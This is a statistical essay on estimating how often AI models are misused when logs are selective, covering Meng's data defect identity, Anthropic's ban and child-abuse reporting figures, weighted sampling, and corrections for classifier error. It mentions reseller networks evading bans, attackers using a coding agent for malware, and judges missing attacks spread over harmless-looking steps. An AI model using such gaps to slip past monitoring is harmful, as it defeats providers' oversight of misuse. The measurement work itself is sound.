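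It might seem that a large enough set of records would make up for selective recording. The provider has complete logs for the 60 million conversations in A, which is more than half of its traffic. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, poses a similar question: is it better to trust a survey of 1% of a population, or a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of it? Meng's answer rests on an exact identity:

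error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The error is the average among the records minus the average in the whole population. The share of the population on record is f. The population's standard deviation is σ, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no property such as misuse. The remaining term, ρ, is the "data defect correlation" between having a record and being misuse, measured across the whole population. It is zero if misuse and innocent use are equally likely to leave a record.

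An analyst who uses A's logs to estimate the overall rate gets an error of 0.10% − 0.18%, or −0.0008. Since f is 0.6, the middle term is 0.816. The value of σ is √(0.0018 × 0.9982), or 0.0424. So ρ is −0.0008 ÷ (0.816 × 0.0424), or about −0.023.

The correlation in A is more than 200 times what random sampling would typically produce from a population of 100 million conversations, though it would look negligible in most research. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that in a random sample, ρ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population size, which here is about 0.0001.

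The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. *Missing data as data* gives the approximation f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ². For A, this is 1.5 × 1 ÷ 0.0231², or about 2,800. The 60 million recorded conversations from A therefore estimate the provider's overall rate about as well as 2,800 conversations drawn at random from all its traffic.

A random sample of 2,800 isn't much use either, because it would contain only about five cases of misuse. Its estimate would typically be off by 0.08 percentage points, the same as A's error. But an analyst with five cases would know the estimate was rough. The usual formula for A's 60 million records gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.099% to 0.101%, far from the true rate of 0.18%.

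Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If traffic doubled in all three configurations, the provider would have 120 million records from A and an even narrower interval, but the error would be the same, because it depends on the share of the population on record and how selective the recording is.

Real surveys have had errors this large. In Meng's analysis of survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, the sample was only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

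Researchers can use the identity to diagnose a bias, but they need further information to correct it. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses data on actual uptake from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to calculate ρ for American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that study, describes the same method of putting the known population figure into the identity and solving for ρ.

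No public body has such a figure for AI misuse. A provider would have to create its own benchmark by labelling a random sample from every route, which it cannot do for a route like C.

### What Anthropic's bans can show

An outsider can apply this reasoning to Anthropic's enforcement figures. The table combines figures from four editions of the company's transparency page. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

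| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

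Between the figures Anthropic published in February 2025 and those from August 2025, bans fell by 37%, while the content it sent to NCMEC rose by 46%. Anthropic stated the same grounds for bans in both editions and gave no reason for the drop. Less misuse, weaker detection or fewer mass-registered accounts could each explain it.

The later rise in bans coincided with rapid growth in Anthropic's business. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold while bans grew 16.5-fold, so bans per million dollars of revenue rose 18%, from about 595 to 700.

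This comparison makes the jump to 11.4 million look much less dramatic, but revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts. A free account brings in no revenue, while more than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. If most banned accounts were free, growth in sales to large companies is of little use for predicting the number of bans.

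An account is also different from a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that get around the company's ban on commercial access from China by running networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts, so a single organisation could add more than 20,000 to the ban total. These networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so an account total may include only part of one operation.

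Judging by the appeals, false alarms may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in both of the last two half-years, but the share of appealed bans it overturned rose from 3.3% in the second half of 2025, according to its January 2026 edition, to 10.6% in the first half of 2026. Overturned bans grew 25-fold while all bans grew eightfold. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to overturn bans. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, although not every wrongly banned user will have appealed.

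The stated grounds for bans widened in January 2026 and may widen again in the next edition. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported in October on a new Anthropic usage policy that targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. The change could add bans in the second half of 2026 even if users behaved as before.

Anthropic has also disclosed a figure closer to a rate. In its filing for a stock market listing, it estimated that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). With revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

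Unlike the ban totals, the revenue estimate has a denominator, but selective recording affects it too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that it covers only customers Anthropic had identified. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September, and warned that the estimate might change as it found activity it had previously missed. Finding such activity would raise the figure. But the figure counts revenue by customer, so it may include a rule-breaker's legitimate use and isn't a minimum for the share of use that breaks the rules.

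The ban series shows that Anthropic's enforcement grew greatly in 2026. To tell whether a typical account became more likely to be abusive, readers would need the total number of accounts, a breakdown of bans by reason, and some measure of how detection had changed.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The rise from 613 to 5,005 pieces of content looks easier to explain. Anthropic named only hash-matching in its August 2025 edition, but also named classifiers in the January 2026 edition. A reader might conclude that Anthropic sent more material because it had started looking for new images as well as known ones.

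The next edition suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the increase. Anthropic did not break down the 5,005 by method, but it did break down the total for the first half of 2026: 84% of those reports came from hash-matching and 13% from the classifier for new material. If the split was similar in late 2025, hash-matching found about 4,200 of the 5,005 pieces, almost seven times the 613 it found in the previous half-year.

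The growth in hash matches must have another explanation. More people may have uploaded images, Anthropic may have extended the check to more products, or the lists of known images may have grown. Anthropic's transparency pages do not include the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations. If matches were counted against an unchanged list, on the same products throughout, and divided by the number of images checked, none of the three could explain a rise in the resulting rate.

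The last two figures in the series, 5,005 and 15,079, are also not directly comparable, because the first counts pieces of content and the second counts reports. One report may cover several images, so the true growth could be more than threefold. The breakdown is also incomplete, since the listed categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total, even with the 193 reports of other offences such as grooming and trafficking.

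### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied how attackers use AI by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

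The 832 accounts were a subset of those banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic had enough detail about their activities to map their techniques. By comparison, Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), repeats that the accounts are a subset, and Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the caveat in full.

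Guru and colleagues nevertheless generalize to all attackers, writing that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their supporting figures describe a change in the mix of selected accounts. The percentage of risky accounts can rise whether the number of attackers is rising, stable or falling.

The odds formula also shows how easily selection could have changed the mix. A share of 33.5% corresponds to odds of 0.50, and 56.1% to odds of 1.28, about 2.5 times as high. If risky and low-risk accounts were equally likely to be selected in the first half of the study, but risky accounts were 2.5 times as likely to be selected as low-risk ones in the second half, selection would produce the whole increase without any change among attackers.

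There is some reason to suspect such a shift, since Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better threat detection may have contributed to the increase. Their risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in those classifiers could affect which accounts the company caught and how high they scored.

Other evidence points to a real change in behaviour. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised network became more common and phishing less common, which fits a move toward later stages of an attack. But these trends come from the same 832 accounts, so they share any selection bias. The median number of techniques per account is more informative. It was 16 in both halves, and it would probably have risen if Anthropic had simply collected more detail about the later accounts. This weakens the explanation that later records were more detailed, but detection could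 still have shifted toward riskier accounts.

Some of the findings hold regardless of how Anthropic selected the accounts, because they are minimum counts that further cases could only raise. If Anthropic classified the accounts correctly, at least 560 banned accounts used its models to write malware, and at least 54 used them for lateral movement (moving from one computer to another inside a compromised network).

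Percentages are less reliable because some actors may be more likely than others to leave enough detail to be included. In the study, 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If 50% of all cyber attackers on Anthropic's services misused Claude Code, but they were four times as likely as the others to leave enough detail for the study, the result would also be 80%. Anthropic could test this by drawing a random sample of all the accounts it banned for cyber misuse and checking what share of those on each product had enough detail to qualify.

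## Estimating misuse in traffic that can be inspected

A provider that keeps whole conversations, as the invented provider does in configuration A, can estimate the misuse rate by having people read a sample. Because misuse is rare, nearly all the conversations they read are innocent, and even if they only occasionally mislabel one as misuse, the false cases can outnumber the real ones.

### How many conversations to read

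In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of misuse in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate if the readers label correctly. The relative standard error is the estimate's typical error as a share of the rate itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of conversations read. When p is small, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of cases in the sample, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 cases. At a rate of 0.18%, the overall rate in the example, readers would need to read about 55,000 conversations to find 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.145% to 0.215%. At two minutes per conversation, this is about 1,800 hours of work, or roughly a year for one person. At A's rate of 0.10%,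 the same precision requires about 100,000 conversations. The required sample size hardly depends on the amount of traffic, so a provider ten times as large would need a sample of about the same size.

A team that finds no misuse in a sample can only put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the team read 3,000 conversations from A and found no cases, it could say only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, or 60,000 cases a month.

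The 3/n limit assumes that readers recognise every case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a more cautious version at OpenAI when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice a new kind in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above 0.0029%, which is almost seven times the 0.0004% limit that 3/n would give.

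### Reading more of the flagged conversations

Readers find misuse much faster among flagged conversations. In A, about 62% of flagged conversations are misuse, compared with 0.02% of the others. But if the provider oversamples flagged conversations, the share of misuse in the sample will be far above the rate in the traffic.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, removes this distortion by weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection.

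Suppose the provider has people read 1,000 of A's flagged conversations and 50,000 of the others, choosing at random within each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in A | 77,970 | 59,922,030 |
| Conversations read | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Misuse found | 616 | 10 |
| Conversations that each reading represents | 78 | 1,198 |
| Estimated cases | 48,030 | 11,984 |
| 95% margin of error | ± 2,350 | ± 7,430 |

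The estimated total is about 60,000 cases, which matches the true number in the example. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two margins' squares, or ± 7,800 cases, which puts the rate between 0.087% and 0.113%. With a simple random sample of the same 51,000 conversations, the margin would be about ± 16,500. Readers would need to review about 228,000 randomly chosen conversations to get the same margin as the weighted design.

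About 91% of the variance comes from the unflagged conversations, because each of the ten cases found there adds almost 1,200 to the total. Having people read every flagged conversation would reduce the margin only from 7,800 to 7,400. A symmetrical margin is also slightly misleading with so few cases, because the true total could be further above the estimate than below it. A count of ten is compatible with an expected count between 4.8 and 18.4, so the check may have missed between 5,700 and 22,000 cases.

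### Pinterest's daily estimates

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of the content its users see breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who helped build the system as Pinterest employees, describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system counts views, so an image that a million people see counts a million times.

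Each day, Pinterest samples images with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its enforcement models. A small constant keeps the probability above zero for every image, and an image without a score receives the day's median. Pinterest then divides each sampled image's contribution by its selection probability, as in the calculation for A. If two images have equal views and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about nine times as likely to be sampled and counts about a ninth as much when it is.

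The risk score therefore affects which images Pinterest examines, but a separate labelling step determines which break a policy. If Pinterest lowers an enforcement threshold, it will remove more images, but the estimation method stays the same. This is a major advantage over tracking ban counts over time, where better detection looks like more misuse.

In three policy areas, sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Favoring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise, however. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because violations with low scores rarely entered the sample but had very large weights when they did. In a second simulation, making the scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63%,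 but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate.

A large language model now labels the images. *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* (Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi, 2025) reports that when people did the labelling, large studies took place only about every six months. Each image needed at least two reviewers, plus a further decision if they disagreed. The model receives the policy in a prompt of about 3,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word) and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 images a day in each of the three policy areas, at about 5% of the cost of human review.

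Before Pinterest starts measuring a new policy area, it compares the model's labels with a "gold set" labelled by policy experts and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. The difference must stay within a set tolerance. Once measurement begins, people label a random part of the daily sample, and Pinterest repeats the test on new gold sets. These checks are needed because models differ widely. In one policy area, models' detection rates ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. The human standard is also imperfect, since three reviewers voting together had a detection rate 3.3 points higher than one reviewer.

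Pinterest publishes each daily estimate on internal dashboards with a 95% confidence interval. It can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual rate by comparing weekly averages, and it alerts a staff member when a change exceeds the limit for that policy. The basic interval covers only sampling error. Pinterest normally doesn't correct the rate for labelling errors, but it does so when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

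Across policies, the estimates correlated only weakly with user reports that reviewers had confirmed. Dobi and colleagues give no coefficient, and Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how weak the correlation is. Farooq and colleagues offer plausible reasons for the weak correlation: people may avoid reporting self-harm because of stigma, and those who look for forbidden content don't report it. User reports are probably an even poorer guide to chatbot misuse, because the person misusing the chatbot is often the only one who sees the conversation.

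### Correcting a count of flags

Sometimes an analyst has a count of flags but cannot have people read the conversations behind them. The analyst can still estimate the misuse rate if the check's two error rates are known from elsewhere. The share of traffic that a check flags has two parts:

flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978:

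true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In A, the check flags 77,970 of 60 million conversations, or 0.12995%. With the correct values for the detection rate (80%) and the false-alarm rate (0.05%), the formula gives the true rate, (0.12995% − 0.05%) ÷ (80% − 0.05%) = 0.10%.

The result is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated rate of misuse |
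|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.100% |
| 70% | 0.05% | 0.114% |
| 80% | 0.06% | 0.088% |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.037% |
| 80% | 0.13% | slightly below zero |

An error of ten percentage points in the detection rate changes the estimate about as much as an error of one hundredth of a point in the false-alarm rate. To measure this check's false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a point with 95% confidence, the provider would have to run the check on about 190,000 conversations known to be innocent. A test set of a few thousand conversations might be enough to compare two classifiers, but it is far too small to measure the false-alarm rate this precisely.

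A negative estimate is a sign that the inputs are inconsistent. If the check flagged 0.13% of innocent conversations, it would produce about 78,000 flags in A even if nobody misused the model, slightly more than it did produce. So unless the difference is due to chance, the false-alarm rate must be lower than assumed. Reporting the estimate as zero would hide this inconsistency. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend discarding combinations of inputs that give negative estimates when testing a range of assumptions.

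Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain the correction can be when the validation study is small. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

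Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) report in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common in practice, and they warn against treating a test's error rates as known exactly. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen first proposed also performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues describe one alternative, the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws new samples from both the main data and the validation data, recalculates the rate each time, and reports the spread of the results.

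The correction makes much less difference when the measured behaviour is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) have security vulnerabilities. The classifier had a detection rate of 82.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, and the correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the same classifier were used to detect misuse in A, it would flag almost 6% of all conversations, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

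### When a language model does the labelling

Providers increasingly use language models to judge conversations, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a model that detects 90% of violations but wrongly labels 0.1% of innocent items as violations. The measured rate would be 90% too high. Correcting for labelling errors can change results considerably. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a correction based on human review to a model's labels for 2,977 British police incident logs. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence of every type of vulnerability, and the intervals for the rarer types remained wide.

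The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot produce an estimate if the check never reports a problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a language model that judges the quality of their company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions reported no failures. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate were both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

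The cause was partly an engineering mistake. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software did not pass the model's quality judgments to the gate. A provider that measures only how well its classifier recognises misuse could overlook a similar fault between the classifier and the published count, so the detection rate in the formula has to cover every step from the conversation to the published count.

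Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did worse on defects visible only by comparing several turns of a conversation, such as a wrong item in a shopping cart. Their study concerns an agent's errors, so its figures do not apply to misuse. But a judge may similarly miss more attacks spread over many harmless-looking steps than blatant requests, and a single detection rate would hide that difference.

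If people can label a random sample of the traffic, the analyst does not need to borrow error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the rate found by human labelers by comparing the model's labels in the sample with its labels in all traffic. Suppose people label 50,000 conversations from A and find 0.11% misuse. The model flags 0.14% of this sample but 0.13% of all of A's traffic, so the sample probably contains slightly more misuse than A's traffic as a whole. The basic version subtracts the difference and gives 0.10%. A refined version subtracts only part of the difference, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

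Both methods depend on the quality of the human labels. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and compared the results with a field that employers had filled in. When people read the postings that the model had flagged as remote but the employers had not, they found that 86% were for remote jobs and that the employers' field was wrong. Farahat also found signs that a reader who could see the salary judged postings differently from one who could not. Reviewers of misuse should therefore probably see flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together, without knowing which were flagged.

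### Why reviewing only the flags is not enough

Many safety teams have good reason to read only flagged conversations, since most of the misuse they can act on will be there. These reviews show what share of flags is correct, but not how much misuse went unflagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias", because usually only people who test positive have their result verified by a definitive examination.

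Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan finds something abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a detection rate of 91%.

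Begg and Greenes developed a correction that takes the share of biopsied patients who had cancer and applies it to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one-eighth). The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or only 57%.

The weighted sample from A gives the same kind of correction. Readers found 616 cases among flagged conversations and 10 among the others, so an analyst who ignored the weights would calculate a detection rate of 98%. With the weights, the rate is 48,030 out of 60,014, or 80%. The correction is valid only if, within each group, the chance that a conversation is read does not depend on whether it is misuse. If staff read unflagged conversations only when a victim had complained, they would find more missed cases than a random sample would contain,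 and the estimated detection rate would be too low.

The correction can also vary widely when readers find few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the scan's corrected detection rate would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one, and 100% with none. In A, with ten missed cases, the detection rate is between about 69% and 89%. If the provider had read only 5,000 unflagged conversations, it would have expected to find one missed case.

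Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had a verification bias their authors had not recognised. Farahat's job postings are a more recent example. The language model that classified them had a false-positive rate below 1%, so checking only the flagged postings would have been reassuring, but the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and a classifier might similarly miss a single malicious request in a long conversation.

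Configuration B makes the problem unavoidable, because it stores only flagged conversations. Reviewers there confirm 48,000 cases among 62,970 flags. To estimate how many cases the check missed, the provider has to borrow the detection rate from A:

estimated cases in B = confirmed cases ÷ detection rate = 48,000 ÷ 0.80 = 60,000

This is the true number only because the check works equally well in both configurations in the example. If it caught 50% of misuse in B, the same 48,000 confirmed cases would imply 96,000 in total, and the files would look the same. The range for B, about 54,000 to 70,000 cases, excludes 96,000 because it accounts for sampling uncertainty in A's detection rate but not for a difference between the two configurations.

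Such a difference is quite possible, because B's customers may write in other languages, build applications that send unusual prompts, or take more care to avoid detection. Edwards and colleagues similarly note that a medical test's error rates from one population are useful in another only if they hold there too.

The provider could settle the question by keeping a random sample of 50,000 of B's unflagged conversations for people to read. They would find about 20 cases of misuse on average if the detection rate were 80%, and about 80 if it were 50%. A sample of 10,000 would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, with about 4 expected cases compared with 16. Customers may object to any storage, but the sample would contain less than 0.2% of a month's conversations.

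### What AI companies have measured

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates of harmful or risky behaviour in samples of real conversations. Their studies show that a provider can measure such rates on a large scale, but neither measures how often users break a usage policy.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They wanted to predict how a new model would behave before its release, so they needed to know how often earlier models had produced disallowed content. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final response in each conversation. The table shows the results per 100,000 responses for the "Thinking" versions of four models.

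| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
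| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The nine rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 274 per 100,000, so according to the grader, at most about 0.27% of responses contained disallowed content. The share could be lower because one response may belong to several categories.

These are rates of model failures, which can differ greatly from rates of misuse. A request for help with a scam breaks the rules, but it isn't counted here if the model refuses. The rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Users may have made fewer such requests, or the newer model may have refused more of them.

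Labelling errors could also account for much of the low rates. If the grader wrongly marked just 2 in 100,000 harmless responses as self-harm content, it would produce more than half of the 3.7 per 100,000 reported for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Without the false-alarm rate for each category, the low rates are only rough indications.

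The sample excludes users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, it also excludes conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime might well opt out of data use or choose a Temporary Chat, so the sample's rates may understate misuse across ChatGPT as a whole. The rates also cannot be used to estimate misuse through the API.

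*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, using an automatic tool that summarises conversations without showing them to staff. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

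Most of these users were probably not breaking any rule, so the study measures risks to users rather than misuse by them. It covers only consumer conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they measured this trend in conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on, and they note that a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

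Outside researchers have begun to get access to such samples. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The pilot studied how people use the products and again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. A sample of that size would also be large enough to measure misuse. If 0.1% of conversations involved misuse, the sample would contain about 250 cases, giving a relative standard error of roughly 6%.

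Until outsiders can run such studies routinely, they depend on what companies choose to measure. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel says that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' usage reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two companies do not mention erotic content, although other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. The companies may have included it in a broader category.

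Researchers without access to providers' logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer 100,000 of its prompts and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they do not show how many people attempt misuse today, because the prompts come from volunteers who knew that others might read them.

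## Scaling up reported incidents, as disease surveillance does

Dividing B's 48,000 confirmed cases by a detection rate of 80% is the same as multiplying them by 1.25. Epidemiologists use multipliers like this to estimate the total number of cases of a disease from the reported ones. Their multipliers usually cover several steps, from falling ill to appearing in national statistics, and some multipliers are in the hundreds. Analysts can apply the same method to public lists of AI incidents, but they know much less about each step than epidemiologists do.

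### Cases nobody sees and cases nobody reports

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two ways that disease surveillance misses cases. Under-ascertainment happens when an infected person never goes to a doctor, so nobody who could report the case knows about it. Underreporting happens when the person does see a doctor, but the doctor misses the diagnosis or doesn't report it to the health authorities.

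The distinction matters because the two problems require different evidence. If the victim of an AI-written romance scam tells a bank and the bank files no report, an auditor could still find the case in the bank's files. If the victim tells nobody, only a survey of the public could find it. Inside an AI company, under-ascertainment occurs when no check examines some of the traffic, and underreporting occurs when staff leave confirmed cases out of the published total.

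Gibbons and colleagues give a simple example with 1,000 reported cases. Suppose that 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those with symptoms see a doctor, and doctors' cases reach the authorities 55% of the time. The analyst works backwards:

1,000 ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.60 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 3,400 infections

Each percentage applies only to people who passed the previous step, and an analyst who ignores this can count the same loss twice. Gibbons and colleagues suspect double-counting in some studies that rebuild the chain step by step. For salmonellosis in the United Kingdom, one such study estimated a multiplier of 40, while two studies that followed people in the community and tested those who fell ill found multipliers of 3.2 and 4.7.

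### How 41,930 infections become a million

Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011) provide a well-documented multiplier in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*. They estimated how many Americans fall ill each year from 31 known causes of food poisoning, including *Salmonella*.

Scallan and colleagues began with laboratory-confirmed infections at the ten sites of FoodNet, a surveillance network. They applied the rates there to the US population of 299 million, which gave 41,930 confirmed *Salmonella* infections a year. FoodNet actively collects laboratory results, so they assumed it received all of them and did not correct for underreporting. For diseases where authorities wait for laboratories to report, the researchers multiplied the reported counts by 1.1 for bacteria and 1.3 for parasites.

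Most of the loss happens earlier, before a patient gives a sample. FoodNet's population surveys asked people who had recently had diarrhoea whether they had sought medical care and given a stool sample. Of those with bloody diarrhoea, 35% had sought care, and 36% of these had given a sample. Without blood, the figures were 18% and 19%. Each patient who gave a sample therefore represents about 8 people with bloody diarrhoea, or about 29 with diarrhoea without blood. Scallan and colleagues weighted these figures by the share of confirmed patients who had severe symptoms.

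They then used surveys of laboratory practice to adjust for laboratories that do not routinely test for a bacterium and for tests that miss it. For *Salmonella*, these steps together gave a multiplier of 29.3 and an estimate of about 1.23 million illnesses. Removing the 11% caught abroad and the 6% of the remainder that did not come from food left 1.03 million.

None of the inputs is known exactly, so Scallan and colleagues gave most of them a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. They then drew a random value for each input from its distribution, calculated the total, and repeated this 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from about 645,000 to 1.68 million illnesses.

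The computer drew the inputs independently, so a value that was too high at one step was often offset by one that was too low at another. Real errors may not cancel out this way, and repeating the calculation cannot remove a bias in the inputs. For example, Hedberg, Johnson and colleagues (2011) argued in a letter that a companion estimate, for unidentified causes of illness, was probably too high because of how the population survey captured norovirus.

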